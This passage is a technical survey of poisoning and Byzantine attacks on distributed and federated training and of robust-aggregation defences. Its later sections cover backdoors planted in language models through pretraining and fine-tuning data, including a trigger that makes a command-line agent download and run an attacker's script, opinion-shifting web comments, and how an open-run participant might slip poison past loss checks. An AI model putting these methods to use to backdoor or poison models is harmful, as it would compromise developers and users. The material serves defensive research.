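*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) sorted attackers by whether they know the honest gradients and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. Attackers without the honest gradients used substitutes computed from clean data on the devices they controlled. In a test on CIFAR10, these attackers lowered accuracy by 45.6 points if they knew the rule and by 44.5 points if they did not. Two earlier attacks, also without the honest gradients, lowered it by 30.0 and 11.8 points. In this test, the design of the attack mattered far more than knowledge of the rule.

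Seeing the honest gradients seems to help the attacker more when the workers' data differ. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built a defence that removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance, much as Sever does. On FEMNIST, their one heterogeneous dataset, its advantage over earlier defences was much larger when the attacker did not know the honest gradients. One would expect this if the attacker's own data do not closely resemble the other workers' data.

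How much an attacker gains from seeing the honest gradients also depends on the number of attackers. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) compared one attack with and without those gradients, on a system that learns to rank search results and uses Krum. Seeing them made the attack more effective when 10% or 20% of the participants were malicious, but the difference shrank at 30% and 40%, because with that many devices the attackers could already learn enough from their own clean updates.

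The attackers in a more recent test knew even less. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) gave each malicious device only its own data and the models the server sent out. The devices could not communicate with one another and did not know the aggregation rule. On six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. It also differs from those attacks in design, so the comparison does not measure how much the missing knowledge would have helped the attackers.

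Researchers who test defences still often grant the attacker full knowledge. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), the attacker by default knows the aggregation rule and every honest gradient. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) justifies a similar assumption by supposing that the attacker intercepts the honest workers' reports on their way to the server. These experiments suggest that assuming full knowledge overstates the threat mainly when there are few attackers or the honest workers' data differ widely.

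## Does it matter whether the same workers or examples stay corrupted in every round?

A server that remembers which workers sent odd gradients last week can use that record today, but only if the attacker still holds the same workers. Four cases differ in what stays the same from round to round:

- Fixed workers: the attacker holds the same f of n workers throughout training.
- Changing workers: the attacker holds f workers in each round, but not always the same ones.
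- A contaminated dataset: the attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the examples before training, which then goes over the same examples again and again.
- A contaminated stream: every example is new, and each is bad with probability ε.

### Small biases that add up

Suppose the honest workers draw their data from one distribution and each sends the gradient of one fresh example per round. Robust aggregation limits the shift that Byzantine workers can cause in a single round to about σ√(f/n). But they can push in the same direction every round, so their shifts add up while the honest workers' noise averages out.

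Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no rule without memory can prevent this. Their proof compares two training problems, which can be illustrated with 100 workers and one parameter θ.

In the clean problem, which has no attackers, each worker sends the gradient θ − 5 with probability 4% and θ otherwise. The average gradient is θ − 0.2, so the best model is θ = 0.2.

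In the attacked problem, 80 honest workers always send θ, so the best model is 0. The other 20 workers are Byzantine. In each round, they draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of workers, out of 100, who would send θ − 5 in the clean problem. That many Byzantine workers send θ − 5, and the other Byzantine workers send θ. The number drawn exceeds 20 in fewer than one round in a billion.

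In both problems the server receives about four copies of θ − 5 and 96 copies of θ in each round. A rule that ignores which worker sent what, such as the trimmed mean, the median or Krum, therefore reaches the same model in both. That model is at least 0.1 from the best one in one of the problems, however many rounds the server runs. For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues give a lower bound on the excess loss of order (f/n)·σ²/μ, provided that f is at least about 4(1 + ln T), or 41 workers for 10,000 rounds.

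A server that records what each worker sends can tell the two problems apart. After 100 rounds of the clean problem, each worker has sent θ − 5 about four times. In the attacked problem, the 20 Byzantine workers have each sent it about 20 times, and the other 80 workers have never sent it.

### Worker momentum

The simplest record is an average. Suppose an honest worker averages its gradients over k rounds, during which the model hardly moves. The errors in the k gradients are independent, each with variance σ², so their sum has variance kσ² and their average has variance kσ²/k² = σ²/k. The standard deviation of the worker's average is therefore σ/√k.

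A constant bias does not shrink in this way. Let σ = 1 and suppose a Byzantine worker adds 0.5 to an honest gradient in every round. In one round, that is half a standard deviation, too little to notice. After 100 rounds, the honest workers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the Byzantine worker's average lies five standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay hidden over k rounds, the attackers must make their bias about √k times smaller. This reduces the error they can cause from about σ√(f/n) to about σ√(f/(nk)), which is the rate for untrusted batches with k rounds in place of m examples.

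In practice workers use momentum, which gives recent gradients more weight:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is worker i's new gradient and mᵢ is the vector it sends. Momentum averages gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. The standard deviation of the noise in an honest worker's vector falls to 23% of σ with β = 0.9 and to 7% with β = 0.99.

The window can't be too long, because old gradients belong to old parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues shrink the step size and 1 − β together, in proportion to 1/√T, so the model moves more slowly as the window gets longer. For 10,000 rounds the window is about 100 rounds, ignoring constants. They proved that the average squared gradient is then at most of order

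σ·√((f + 1)/(nT)),

for nonconvex losses too. This goes to zero as training continues, so the floor for rules without memory disappears. With 4 Byzantine workers, training needs about five times as many rounds as it would without attackers. The result covers workers with identically distributed data, so it does not remove the heterogeneity floor.

They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 with 25 workers, usually 5 of them Byzantine. Without momentum, every robust rule lost a good deal of accuracy under an attack that hides small perturbations within the noise in honest workers' gradients. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centred clipping, with the previous round's result as its reference point, did best in almost every test, but *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later redesigned the attacks to get around it.

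If the same workers stay corrupted in every round, the others can also expel them. In the protocol of *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), a participant that breaks the rules has some probability p of being caught in the next round. It can break the rules only about 1/p times on average before it is caught, or ten times if p is 10%.

### Building trust in a source

In *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) studied how much a record of past behaviour helps when the task is only to estimate averages. In each of T rounds, n sensors report readings, and the algorithm must estimate that round's mean before it sees the next round's readings. A fraction ε of the sensors is bad, and these are the same sensors in every round. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all rounds.

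If the clean readings have variance 1, an algorithm that treats each round separately can be off by about √ε in every round. Its total error over T rounds, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, is then about √(εT). Kane and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with a total error of order √ε·log T. With ε = 1% and 10,000 rounds, the totals are 10 and 0.9, ignoring constants. An algorithm that could wait until the last round before giving its estimates would have a total error of 0.1.

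Their algorithm gets this improvement by combining outlier detection with trust in sensors whose earlier readings were sound. It is unclear whether the log T factor is necessary. Kane and colleagues removed it for readings with independent coordinates, but with an algorithm that needs a number of sensors exponential in the dimension.

Federated learning is a motivation for the theorem, but the theorem does not cover training. It assumes that the attacker chooses all its readings before the first round and that the true means do not depend on earlier estimates. In training, the next gradient depends on the current model, and Byzantine workers can react to it.

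### What a changing set destroys

Suppose the attacker corrupts 4 of 20 workers, chosen at random in each round. The probability that a given worker is never corrupted in ten rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so on average only about two of the 20 workers are never corrupted in that time. After 100 rounds, almost certainly every worker has been corrupted at least once.

Worker momentum doesn't help if a new random 20% of workers is corrupted in each round. Suppose every false message adds s to the honest gradient. A plain average of one worker's messages over 100 rounds then includes about 20 false ones, give or take four, so every worker's average is off by about 0.2s. The averages cluster fairly closely around the wrong value, and the server has no clean group to compare them with.

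The server could instead aggregate robustly in each round and average the results over time. This limits the damage, since 16 of the 20 workers are honest in any round. But the attackers can bias every round's result in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that bias.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that no algorithm can converge if the Byzantine workers can change in every round. Suppose the 20 Byzantine workers in their attacked problem are chosen at random again in each round. Each worker then sends θ − 5 in about four rounds out of 100, just as in the clean problem, so even a complete record of who sent what can't be used to tell the two problems apart.

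Three years earlier, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) had let the faulty machines change in every round and still tolerated almost half of the machines being faulty. The results are consistent because Chen and colleagues' workers compute gradients over all the data they hold. This averages many gradients within one round, as momentum does over many rounds. So a changing set of faulty workers is harmful when honest workers can average only a few gradients between switches.

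### Averaging inside the round

Workers could make the bias small enough for T rounds by using large batches in every round. Each batch would need about T examples, so each worker would compute about T² gradients in total. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 million gradients, compared with 10,000 at one gradient per round.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, get the same small bias with far fewer gradients. Their method, DynaBRO, does the following in each round:

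1. Draw a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Let each worker compute 2ᴶ gradients at the current model, from fresh examples.
3. Aggregate the workers' messages robustly three times: with one gradient per worker, with the average of the first half of each worker's gradients, and with the average of all of them. Call the results a, b and c.
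4. Update the model with a + 2ᴶ·(c − b). If 2ᴶ is larger than T, use only a.

The factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets the probability of drawing level J, so on average the corrections add up to the difference between aggregating one gradient per worker and aggregating about T. With T = 1,024, there are ten levels, and each requires one gradient per worker on average. An average of ten gradients per worker therefore gives the same bias as aggregating about a thousand. The estimate is noisier, but the noise averages out over the rounds.

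DynaBRO keeps nothing from earlier rounds, so a switch between rounds does no harm. A switch within a round is dangerous, for example when some of a worker's examples are poisoned and others are clean, because the factor 2ᴶ would magnify the attack. Dorfman and colleagues added a filter that compares b and c. Noise from clean examples can separate b and c only by a distance proportional to 1/√(2ᴶ), so if they are further apart, the server uses only a.

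Let S be the number of rounds with a switch inside them, V the largest possible error in an honest gradient, and γ = 2κ + 1/n. Up to logarithms, the average squared gradient is at most of order

V·√(LΔγ/T) + V²γ·S/T.

The term with √(1/T) is the rate without switches. If V, L, Δ and γ all equal 1 and T = 10,000, it is 0.01. A hundred switching rounds add 0.01, and a thousand add 0.1. DynaBRO therefore tolerates about √T switching rounds without worsening the rate, and beyond that the error grows in proportion to S. If every round contains a switch, the error never vanishes, as the impossibility result implies.

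Worker momentum lacks this tolerance. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that defeats it with on the order of √T switches. The table compares how much history different methods use, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors for momentum.

| Method | Window | Window for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alistarh and colleagues' running averages | T rounds | 10,000 |
| *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* | T^(5/8) rounds | 316 |
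| Worker momentum | √T rounds | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T gradients, all in the current round | 13 |

One experiment used MNIST and 17 workers, with a new random set of 8 Byzantine workers every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every K from 5 upward. Momentum with β = 0.99, which averages gradients over about 100 rounds, failed at K = 100. Momentum with β = 0.9 still worked at K = 20 but got worse at shorter intervals.

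In experiments on CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers could turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. When each worker had a 1% chance per round of turning Byzantine for ten rounds, about 9% of workers were Byzantine at a time, and momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When about a third of the workers were Byzantine at a time, and sometimes more than half, DynaBRO did much better. Every method used the same total number of gradients. The experiments left out the filter.

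The theory assumes that all honest workers draw from one distribution and that no honest gradient differs from the true gradient by more than V. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether a similar filter could work with momentum.

### Workers that come and go

In federated learning with many phones, the server contacts only some of them in each round. Even if the attacker holds the same phones throughout, the share of Byzantine workers among those contacted varies from round to round. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and a 10% chance of contacting each, the Byzantine workers outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Robust aggregation gives no protection in those rounds.

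In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) let the server keep the latest momentum vector of every worker. In each round, the server shrinks the old vectors slightly and aggregates all 25, so the Byzantine share is always 20%. They proved that the final error from differences in the workers' data is of order (f/n)·ζ², the same as when every worker participates in every round. In the earlier methods they compare with, sparse communication raises the final error.

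The proof covers a much smaller Byzantine share than the experiments. In the noise-free case, with a typical constant for the aggregation rule and a 10% chance of contact, it allows a share of about 0.2%, while Otsuka and colleagues tested 20%. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with centred clipping, their method was the most accurate in most settings, while ordinary federated averaging, with or without momentum, collapsed in the first epoch. Their method did poorly with some other aggregation rules. They have not yet tested attacks aimed at the stored vectors.

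The stored vectors also take up memory. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a million phones would require about 44 terabytes. The method also assumes that honest workers stay honest. If the attacker could move from phone to phone, the server would go on using the messages the attacker had sent from earlier phones.

A method with a trusted dataset does not need a record of past rounds. The theory of *Bant* (2025) requires at least one honest worker in each stretch of local training, but it need not be the same worker each time.

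### Bad examples in a stream

In a stream, the number of bad examples in a batch is random. Suppose 5% of examples are bad, each batch holds 100, and the trimmed mean drops the ten largest and ten smallest values of each coordinate. A batch contains five bad examples on average, but 1.1% of batches contain more than ten. In a run of 10,000 steps, an attacker could move the average arbitrarily far in about 115 batches.

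Dropping 15 values from each end reduces the expected number of such batches to 0.4, but it discards 30% of the values, most of them clean. Larger batches solve the problem while discarding a smaller share of the values. With 1,000 examples per batch and the same 10% trimmed from each end, fewer than one batch in a billion exceeds the limit.

*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) avoids the batch limit by training on one example at a time. The method clips each gradient at a threshold equal to a quantile of the lengths of clean gradients at the current parameters. The attacker resembles Huber's, except that the distribution of bad gradients may depend on the current parameters.

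The choice of quantile determines the error. Let B be the root mean square length of the noise in a clean gradient, and suppose that training is near a stationary point, where the gradients are almost pure noise. If ε = 1% and the threshold is the 99th percentile, the threshold is at most 10B by Chebyshev's inequality. One step in a hundred uses a bad gradient, which is clipped to a length of at most 10B, so bad gradients contribute at most 0.1B to the average. Shortening the longest clean gradients also adds an error of at most 0.1B. In general, both errors are of order B√ε, or B·ε^(1−1/q) if the noise has a bounded q-th moment.

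Merad and Gaïffas proved a bound of this order on the gradient for nonconvex losses, with the best possible dependence on ε. With ε = 1% and bounded variance, the root mean square gradient ends up at most about 0.27B. The proof requires a step size of at most ε²/L, which is 10,000 times smaller than 1/L when ε = 1%, so training would be slow. It also requires the region where the gradient is small to be bounded. The bound is far weaker than Sever's because B measures the whole noise vector, which has a length of 100σ in the Sever example.

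The clean quantile isn't known in advance, so the practical version estimates it from the lengths of recent gradients, which are all it needs to store. Because some of those gradients are bad, it uses a percentile no higher than about 1 − 2ε. On small networks with 2% corruption, the test loss fell more steadily than with fixed thresholds, which were slower and sometimes failed. On logistic regression, no method came close to the true parameters.

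*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a single-pass algorithm whose error does not depend on the dimension d. It estimates a mean to within O(√ε) when a fraction ε of the examples is contaminated and the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. Its memory is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier methods with this accuracy had to store about d² numbers. With 10,000 parameters, d² is 100 million. The algorithm also needs about d²/ε examples, which is 10 billion at that size with 1% contamination. Merad and Gaïffas knew of no implementation.

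### What a fixed dataset allows

Averaging over rounds can expose a Byzantine worker when workers draw fresh data in each round, because their noise cancels. Repeated passes over a dataset do not expose a bad example in the same way, because an example has the same gradient each time training returns to the same parameters. Further passes therefore do not lower the floor of order σ√ε.

With a fixed dataset, the trainer can re-examine the same examples using a better model, which is how Sever caught the last outliers in the spam experiment. The trainer can then discard them and retrain from scratch, which removes their influence on the model. In a stream, a bad example has already changed the parameters by the time anyone recognises it, and the trainer can't retrain without a stored copy of the clean examples.

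Removing bad examples from a fixed dataset is also permanent. Suppose 10,000 of a million examples are bad, and a filter removes 90% of them along with a few good ones. The filter runs once, and training continues with about 0.1% contamination, which lowers the floor by a factor of about three for every later step. A stream with 1% contamination brings another 10,000 bad examples with every million, so the filter has to run for as long as training does.

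A stream can regain some of this advantage if each example identifies its source and the same sources contribute repeatedly. Kane and colleagues describe a company that asks the same users to rate one new feature after another. Each rating is new, but a competitor's fake account stays the same, so the company can stop counting its ratings.

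## Which model fits the poisoning threats that training runs face?

Before using any of these theorems, a trainer has to decide which attacker to expect. That depends on who can access the training data and who can access the machines. The table compares four settings.

| Setting | Likely attacker | What the attacker controls | Plausible budget | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish online | Some documents, before training | Hundreds to tens of thousands of documents, a tiny share of the data | Contaminated examples |
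| Fine-tuning and feedback data | A contractor or a user | The examples or ratings it submits | Tens to thousands of examples, sometimes several percent of the data | Poisoned worker if the trainer records who wrote what, otherwise contaminated examples |
| Production federated learning | Someone who has compromised phones, or a dishonest member organisation | The data on a device, sometimes its software too | A small share of many phones, or one of a few organisations | Poisoned or Byzantine worker |
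| Training open to strangers' machines | Anyone with suitable hardware | A machine and every message it sends | Possibly a large share of the machines | Byzantine worker |

### Text from the web

Companies that pretrain large language models usually control the machines they use, so few outsiders could send a false gradient. Outsiders can reach the training data more easily, because it comes from websites that they can buy, edit or comment on.

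Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to get chosen content into training data collected from the web. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each person who trains on them has to download the images. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot captures it, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of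 English Wikipedia.

They found no sign that anyone had carried out the domain attack. Six datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, so a downloader can discard images that have changed. The check also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

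Public comment sections give an attacker access to far more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a training set. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

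0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which automated tools could do. The true number may be higher, because Graf and colleagues didn't post on live websites, where spam protection might block many comments. They also tested only one filtering pipeline.

An attacker who posts comments is close to the one in Huber's model. The attacker chooses the text in advance, and chance decides which comments survive and how many. Of 190,000 attempts, 250 survive on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone who buys expired domains knows more, because they can study the public list of images before choosing which to replace. That resembles strong contamination, except that the buyer can replace only images whose domains are for sale and cannot change the captions.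 For training, this extra knowledge changes the achievable error by only a constant factor.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%, which becomes a lot of text as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

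They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With three runs per combination, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Its success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly worse text. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

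The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%. For the 600-million-parameter model it was 0.0035%, about 22 times as much, and yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

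The estimate of 190,000 pages for web comments is based on the assumption that a comment affects a model as much as one of Souly's documents does. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, far less text than 420,000 tokens. An attacker who relies on comments may need many more than 250.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

For a contaminated fraction ε of 0.0000016, the floor on the gradient error is

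σ√ε ≈ 0.0013σ,

if we count each token as an example. Ordinary sampling error is much larger. In the best possible rate for convex losses, it contributes a term proportional to σ√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of examples. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is σ√(1/20) ≈ 0.22σ, about 170 times the corruption term. Language models don't have convex losses and neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide. But by this measure an attacker with 250 documents achieves almost nothing.

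A backdoored model can satisfy such a bound because the true loss is an average over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. If one clean document in a billion contains it, and the backdoor raises the loss on that document by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00000001. Even reaching the exact minimum of the true loss would barely constrain what the model does after the trigger.

The small fraction ε also understates how much of the relevant data the attacker controls. Only 0.00016% of all tokens are poisoned, but practically every training document that contains the trigger is. The attacker therefore supplies far more than half of the examples of what to write after the trigger, so a robust estimator has no honest majority to follow.

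A small model illustrates why the number of documents could matter more than the share. Suppose one parameter w affects the output only when the trigger is present. It starts at 0, the attacker wants it to be 1, and each poisoned document moves it 1% of the remaining distance. After 250 poisoned documents,

w = 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

while after 100 it is 0.63. Clean documents have a gradient of zero for w, so it makes no difference whether there are a million of them or a billion.

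In a real network, triggered and ordinary text share parameters, so training on clean data can interfere with the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on only clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Filtering by variance would probably miss such poison too. If every poisoned gradient has a component of length r along the same direction, the poison adds about εr² to the variance in that direction. Sever looks for variance beyond the clean limit of σ², and the added variance stays below that limit as long as r is less than σ/√ε, or about 790σ. A Sever-style filter can therefore leave in place poisoned gradients hundreds of times as long as the typical clean variation along that direction. These gradients hardly move the average, which is all the filter is designed to protect.

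### How far the number 250 carries

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They tried to make a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the malicious command.

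When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion, and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols placed in the agent's context worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. On clean prompts, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

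They then lowered the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models. So a similar amount of poison was enough for a simple behaviour but barely enough for a complicated one that also had to survive later training. The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run.

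Graf and colleagues tried to change a model's opinions instead of planting a trigger. Their poison praised one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the rate at which the model preferred the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million parameters, it reduced the increase from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

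After clean fine-tuning, the poison had a weaker effect in Graf's larger models and a stronger one in Hu's. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour the poison taught, since ordinary fine-tuning can correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Nobody has yet tested either attack from start to finish on a model as large as those that leading companies train.

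### Fine-tuning examples and feedback

After pretraining, companies fine-tune their models on much smaller datasets. Contractors write many of the examples, and some companies also learn from users' ratings. A dishonest contractor or user can write whole examples but has no access to the training machines.

Here too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes tens of poisoned examples as enough for many fine-tuning backdoors.

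Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences in response to prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those sequences, which contain no German. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean sequences to the training data, which the original model had written for users with other names, the copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German and still answered everyone else in English.

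In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German habit. Clean examples of the same task without Michael show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the share of the habit that the model shows after the trigger is

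1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + q·C)).

The constants a and b measure how hard it is for training to change the response to the task and to the name, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With the illustrative values a = 50 and b = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because the constants were not derived independently.

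The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned the behavior. When general instruction data replaced the clean sequences, the rate fell back to zero. When the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the poison again. The experiments covered only a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models.

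This is consistent with the contamination theorems, which bound the worst that any attacker with a given budget can do. But it means that a particular set of poisoned examples can become more harmful as its share falls, in this case from 100% to under 5%. Clarke and colleagues cite studies in which dilution had the opposite effect. In one, poison that made up less than about 5% of human preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of harmful requests.

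Which model fits depends on whether the trainer knows who wrote each example. Suppose 200 contractors write 500 examples each and one of them is malicious. If the trainer keeps the names, one worker out of 200 is poisoned, and the trainer can compare contractors with one another. If the trainer shuffles everything together, 0.5% of the examples are contaminated. If all the contractors' data come from one distribution, keeping the names lowers the error floor for estimating an average from order σ√0.005 ≈ 0.07σ to order σ√(0.005/500) ≈ 0.003σ. But 500 examples could be enough for a backdoor whether or not the trainer keeps the names.

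Recording which contractor supplied which data makes it possible to examine a suspicious contractor's data alone. But Clarke's results show that fine-tuning a model on those data and testing it isn't a reliable check, because a backdoor may appear only once the data are mixed with everyone else's.

Counting sources is harder when the data come from the public. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If each account counts as a worker, one person can supply many workers, and whether f < n/2 holds depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts.

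### Phones and hospitals

In federated learning, the participants own both the data and the devices. A participant who only types misleading text on a phone is a poisoned worker, while one who has replaced the phone's software is a Byzantine worker, because they can send any vector. A single attacker may have devices of both kinds.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that research had exaggerated the danger to systems in commercial use. They identified the attackers a production system could realistically face and tested untargeted attacks, including new ones of their own, on three datasets. Simple defences made the attacks largely ineffective. *BadSampler* (2024) said the usual assumptions about the number of participants, the share of them that are compromised and the attacker's knowledge were still unrealistic, and tested its own attack with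 the parameters of production systems.

The size of the system explains much of this. Suppose an attacker has compromised 10,000 of 10 million phones, and the server contacts 1,000 phones at random in each round. On average, one of those is compromised, and the chance that more than ten are is about one in 100 million. If a trimmed mean drops the ten largest and ten smallest values of each coordinate, its guarantee therefore holds in practically every round. The remaining error is of order ζ√0.001 ≈ 0.03ζ, where ζ measures how much honest phones' average gradients differ.

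Having so many phones is also a drawback, because the server contacts each one only once on average over 10,000 rounds. It never collects enough messages from any phone to judge it by its past behavior. Worker momentum has no earlier gradients to average, and the corrupted phones nearly always change from one round to the next.

In a network of ten hospitals, one dishonest hospital is 10% of the workers, and the error floor is about 0.3ζ, ten times that of the phones. But the server receives updates from every hospital in every round and can build up a record of each.

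These calculations concern untargeted attacks. The findings for language models suggest that a backdoor might need no more than 250 poisoned examples, and an attacker with 10,000 phones could insert far more. Whether the backdoor would survive in a federated system depends on how the server combines the updates.

### Training runs open to strangers

Until recently, groups that trained language models over the internet admitted only approved participants, as in the runs for INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone could join, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In every round, each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and uploaded a compressed record of the changes to its parameters. This required at least eight high-end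 graphics processors per participant.

A validator checks an update by applying it to the model and measuring whether the loss falls on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on the data it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. If the improvement is greater on the other data, the participant probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Updates from participants with good scores enter the average after being rescaled based on the median update length, so no one can dominate the average by sending an enormous vector.

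The Byzantine model describes the attackers here well, because they can send anything, watch the model change, and return in every round. Like clipping with a fixed radius, though, the rescaling is not robust aggregation in the strict sense, because an attacker can move the average even when all the honest vectors are identical. The defense then depends on the loss check, which can catch the attacker only if the update makes ordinary text harder to predict.

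A backdoor needn't do that. Covenant's participants used batches of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one local step covered about 393,000 tokens. The poison in Souly's experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, slightly more than that. A malicious participant could do its assigned work properly and add one poisoned document to each batch. It would train on 250 poisoned documents in nine rounds, and its updates would still lower the loss on its assigned data. Averaging with other participants' updates would weaken the poison's effect in each round, so it's unclear how many rounds the attack would need.

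*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A gatekeeper verifies each machine's software package before letting it join. This makes it harder to join with altered software, but participants still own the machines and might find ways to change what they send after joining.

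The theorems on robust aggregation fit Agora less well because they assume that each worker computes a gradient for the whole model. Agora splits the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine holds only one. A machine in the third stage passes its intermediate results to the fourth, so false results would affect the rest of the computation on that batch before any averaging.

An open run also has no natural limit on f. If 20 participants contribute to a round, an attacker with one set of processors makes up 5% of them. An attacker who can afford ten sets makes up half, and the guarantees for Byzantine workers no longer apply. The defence therefore depends partly on the price of the hardware.

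### What verification removes

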